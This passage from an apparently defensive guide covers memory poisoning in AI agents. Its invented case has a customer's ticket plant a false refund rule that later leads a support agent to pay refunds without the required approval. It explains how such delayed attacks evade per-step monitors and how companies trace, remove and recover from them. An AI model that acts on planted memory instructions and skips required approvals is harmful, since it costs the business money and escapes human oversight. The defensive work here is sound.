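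| Every retrieval, with the query and the entries that reached the model | Which sessions could the entry have influenced? |
| Every tool call that followed, with its values and any approval | Which actions need a review? |

Retrievals are the easiest of these to miss. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that a log of tool calls shows a retrieval only if the agent itself called a search tool. If the surrounding software adds memories to the context, as HERMES does with its notes, the retrieval won't appear in the log unless that software records each load as a separate event.

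A retrieval log shows that an entry was in the context, but not that it caused the action. To test for cause, an investigator can repeat the request without the entry. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour while the agent is running, and *MemAudit* (2026) looks afterwards for such causes and for structural anomalies in the store. The simplest test removes one entry at a time, but it fails when two entries contain the same false rule, because one always remains. The investigator should therefore also repeat the request without any of the suspect entries.

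### Why the delay defeats step-by-step monitoring

Suppose the shopper's ticket arrived on 3 August, before the company moved the second approval into the payment software. A monitor that checks each step separately finds nothing wrong that day, because the agent correctly answers a complaint about a wardrobe door. On 24 August the agent pays a £900 refund, following a note in its memory. By then the ticket has left the context, so neither step contains both the shopper's claim and its effect.

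The victim may not remember the action that planted the entry either. In an invented example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with" button and forgets about it. Weeks later, the company commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's advice.

A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this delay in 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a series of interactions with an agent that has memory. The computer scientist's article about the work, republished by the technology site Stuff, names four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor attacks in particular could escape checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying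 at the next before the attack took effect, so a monitor that closes a case after a few quiet sessions would miss them.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news article, says the study appeared in IEEE Access and that simulated attacks can't show how common such attacks are in practice. The study is a good reason to follow an agent across sessions, but neither article describes a detection method or gives detection rates, so the study can't be used to estimate how many attacks this would catch.

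Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* describes preliminary experiments with financial agents. It reports, without giving figures, that many common defences often detected a dormant instruction only after the agent had carried out risky actions, and that in many cases nobody could reliably trace the original source.

Some newer detectors examine a whole series of steps. *DriftNet* (2026) works on recorded logs and tries to mark the step where an injection entered and the later steps it corrupted. It also uses a list of the user's contacts, because forwarding a document to a colleague can look identical in the log to forwarding it to a thief. But its series have only 3 to 11 steps, and a support agent may handle thousands of tickets in the three weeks between the note and the refund. Entry identifiers are a more practical way to connect the two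 events than examining a longer series.

The company can also compare each day's refunds with the approvals in the payment log, which takes less work. This check would have exposed the £900 refund on 25 August without any analysis of the memory.

### Why deleting the entry is not enough

By the time someone finds a planted entry, its content may exist in many other places. In their MemoryDojo benchmark, Yang and colleagues distinguish two effects by comparing copies of the store from before and after the session with the hostile text. They call the effect persistence when a later session retrieves an entry written in that first session, and propagation when it retrieves hostile content that the agent wrote afterwards. Deleting the original entry stops persistence but not propagation.

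At the support company, the false rule could remain in a summary, a saved procedure, a cached answer, an open conversation or a backup. The agent that handles escalations may have its own copy. If the original ticket is still available, the agent could read it again and save the same note.

If the agent keeps revising a learned procedure, later versions may share no wording with the ticket and still omit the approval. Deleting the first version would leave the later ones in use.

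After deleting an entry, the company has to check the result for each memory system. By default, *memorywire* writes each entry to every connected system, and if one fails during a later operation, the others carry on. A deletion can therefore succeed in four systems and fail in the fifth. Cognee, one of the systems that *memorywire* supports, doesn't expose its internal identifiers when it saves an entry through its public interface, so external software can't delete single records.

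### Recovering from one planted entry

In this invented example, a bookkeeper at the furniture retailer notices on 28 September that a £260 refund has no second approval. The order of work would suit most services.

**Containment.** The company turns off the agent's refund tool and pauses everything that writes to memory, including the nightly job, which could otherwise merge the false rule into a new entry during the investigation. It copies the store and the logs as evidence. The agent can keep answering questions without its memory.

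**Tracing.** The log for the £260 refund leads to a summary, then to an older summary, and finally to the note from the ticket. The investigator now searches in the other direction. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives a procedure for this. For each faulty memory m in the set F, it finds a starting point r(m), usually the step that produced the memory, and collects everything reachable from there through recorded dependencies:

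A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)), for every m in F

An item counts as affected only if a link connects it to the fault; coming later is not enough. This keeps unrelated refunds from the same weeks out of the review. In the example, the search finds ten items, including the planted entry.

| Date | Item | What it drew on | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Planted entry | The shopper's ticket | Revoke |
| 24 August | Refund 1, £900, to the shopper | Planted entry | Review |
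| 24 August | Learned procedure for large refunds | Refund 1 | Withdraw every version |
| 31 August | Summary A, a customer profile | Planted entry and two honest notes | Rebuild from the honest notes |
| 4 September | Refund 2, £620, to another customer | Procedure | Review |
| 7 September | Summary B, on refund practice | Summary A and ordinary notes | Rebuild from the ordinary notes |
| 8 September | Refund 3, £150, to the shopper | Summary A | Check the amount; no approval was necessary |
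| 11 September | Refund 4, £480, to another customer | Procedure and summary B | Review |
| 15 September | Refund 5, £340, to the shopper | Summary A | Review |
| 21 September | Refund 6, £260, to another customer | Summary B | Review |

Only the first refund used the planted entry itself. Searching the log for retrievals of that entry would have missed the other five. Refund 4 also shows the weakness of removing one entry at a time, since the procedure and summary B each led to the same mistake.

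**Removal.** *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different repair for each type of record. The system permanently revokes a false belief and quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies until it can rebuild them from sources that are still valid. It also blocks new records that depend on a revoked one, which helps prevent the false rule from returning. Its six record types don't include learned procedures, so the retailer needs its own rule for those. An employee should write the replacement procedure from the company's refund policy, because the agent's records of successful refunds also lack the approval step.

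The method can repair only recorded derivations. If the nightly job had dropped the link between the planted entry and summary A, the search would have missed summary A and everything that depended on it except refund 4, which it would still have reached through the procedure.

**Past actions.** Restoring the memory doesn't recover the refunded money. MemTX only records that someone has to undo a reversible tool action, and it logs an executed refund as irreversible, so people have to decide what to do about it. The six refunds total £2,750. Refund 3 was below the £200 limit, and employees check the other five against the order records and original tickets. If they find that the three other customers were entitled to their money but the shopper was not entitled to refunds 1 and 5, the retailer tries to recover £1,240. It should also look for promises in the agent's emails, since the agent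 may have told customers that no approval was necessary.

**Verification by fresh queries.** The company clears the caches, starts new sessions and repeats the requests behind all six refunds, with a dummy in place of the payment tool. It also tries requests with different wordings and requests for large refunds for new customers, and searches every store for entries with the same meaning as the false rule. Then it runs the nightly job and repeats the whole test, in case the job recreates the rule from a source that nobody cleaned. The test also includes ordinary questions. If the agent can no longer find the shopper's preferred delivery time, which was in one of the legitimate notes, the repair removed too much.

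### Snapshot or selective removal

The alternative is to restore the whole store from a snapshot taken before 3 August. This also removes contaminated entries that the tracing missed, but it loses everything the agent has learned since. If the agent saves 50 entries a day, it saves 2,850 in the 57 days from 3 August to 28 September. The rollback would discard 2,846 unaffected entries to remove the planted entry, two summaries and a procedure.

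A clean snapshot may not exist. If the company keeps snapshots for 30 days and the entry was planted before then, every snapshot contains it. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back notes that customers have since asked the company to delete, so the company has to apply those deletions again.

Selective removal keeps the legitimate entries but can leave hidden copies of the planted one. Entries that mix true and false statements are also hard to clean up, because deleting them loses facts and editing them requires someone who knows which part is false. For the support agent, selective removal is the better choice if the log covers every merge. If it doesn't, the company should restore the snapshot in a separate store and copy into it only the newer entries whose origin it can establish.

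There is little evidence on how well either method works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none that reported how often recovery succeeded or how much overhead it added. *memorywire* reports that its record of each entry's source helped most in recovering a poisoned store in tests with its companion benchmark, PurgeBench.

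MemTX has been tested more broadly. In July 2026, Li and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B. Of the 90 cases, 60 contained a trap and 30 were ordinary tasks. MemTX was the only method that caused no downstream harm on any model, although its overall result on GPT-5.5 was statistically tied with the best alternative. The researchers wrote the cases to cover the six kinds of failure that MemTX addresses, so the test favours their system. Only one of the six concerns incomplete rollback. They also had a program check more than 5.5 million possible states of a small version of MemTX. Their checks exposed an error in which a cancelled operation left derived records active. After they fixed it, the program found no violations, but this result covers only MemTX's records of what needs repair, not whether anyone recovers the money.

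### Expiry dates and users' own controls

In his interview with Help Net Security, Idan Habler of Cisco recommends managing agent memory as strictly as passwords and system configurations, with expiry dates and explicit authorisation. Expiry limits the damage from entries that nobody detects. If notes from tickets had expired after 30 days, the planted entry would have disappeared on 2 September, but the summaries and the procedure would have survived if they had received new dates. An entry derived from others should therefore expire no later than the first of its sources to expire. With that rule, the planted entry could have influenced only the first of the six refunds.

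The same rule would have removed summary A with its two legitimate notes, so the nightly job would have to rebuild it from whatever was still valid. *memorywire* can choose which entries expire by age, type, confidence or the time since a search last returned them. Choosing by last use keeps a planted entry that the agent retrieves often, and may delete an important address that the agent needs once a year.

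Users can help find false entries if they can see each entry's exact text, its source and everything derived from it. An employee would probably recognise that the retailer has no such refund rule, but the shopper has no reason to report it. Letting people inspect entries about themselves therefore works against false claims made by strangers, but not against lies they tell in their own favour.

When a user deletes an entry, the system should also delete derived entries and cached copies, and remove the data from backups by a stated date. *Always-On Agents* found no work that both specifies how a deletion should spread through all dependent entries, indexes, summaries and later actions and proves that the data is gone. Until such proof exists, a company should promise only the deletions it can check. Deletion can also destroy evidence, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists as an open question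 whether a system can remove poisoned memory without making later audits impossible. *memorywire* hides a deleted entry by default and erases it only on request. A company should hide deleted entries while it investigates. Afterward, it can erase the text and keep only the identifier, the dates and the links between entries.

### Who may turn the memory back on

Neither the agent nor the person who approved the planted entry should decide whether the agent's memory is safe. At the furniture retailer, the manager responsible for refunds should confirm that the payment rules are correct, and a security reviewer should confirm the tracing and the fresh queries. Both need to agree before the agent uses the memory again, and the company has to name their deputies in advance so that nobody feels pressure to skip the decision when one of them is away.

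The company can then restore access in stages. At first, the agent can read the repaired store but not write to it. After several days without a recurrence, the company allows writes again, with an employee approving each entry that came from a ticket. *memorywire*'s review page has an option to approve entries automatically after a reviewer has made the same decision several times, which should stay off during the recovery. The company restores the refund tool last, after the payment software has refused every test refund that lacked a valid approval.
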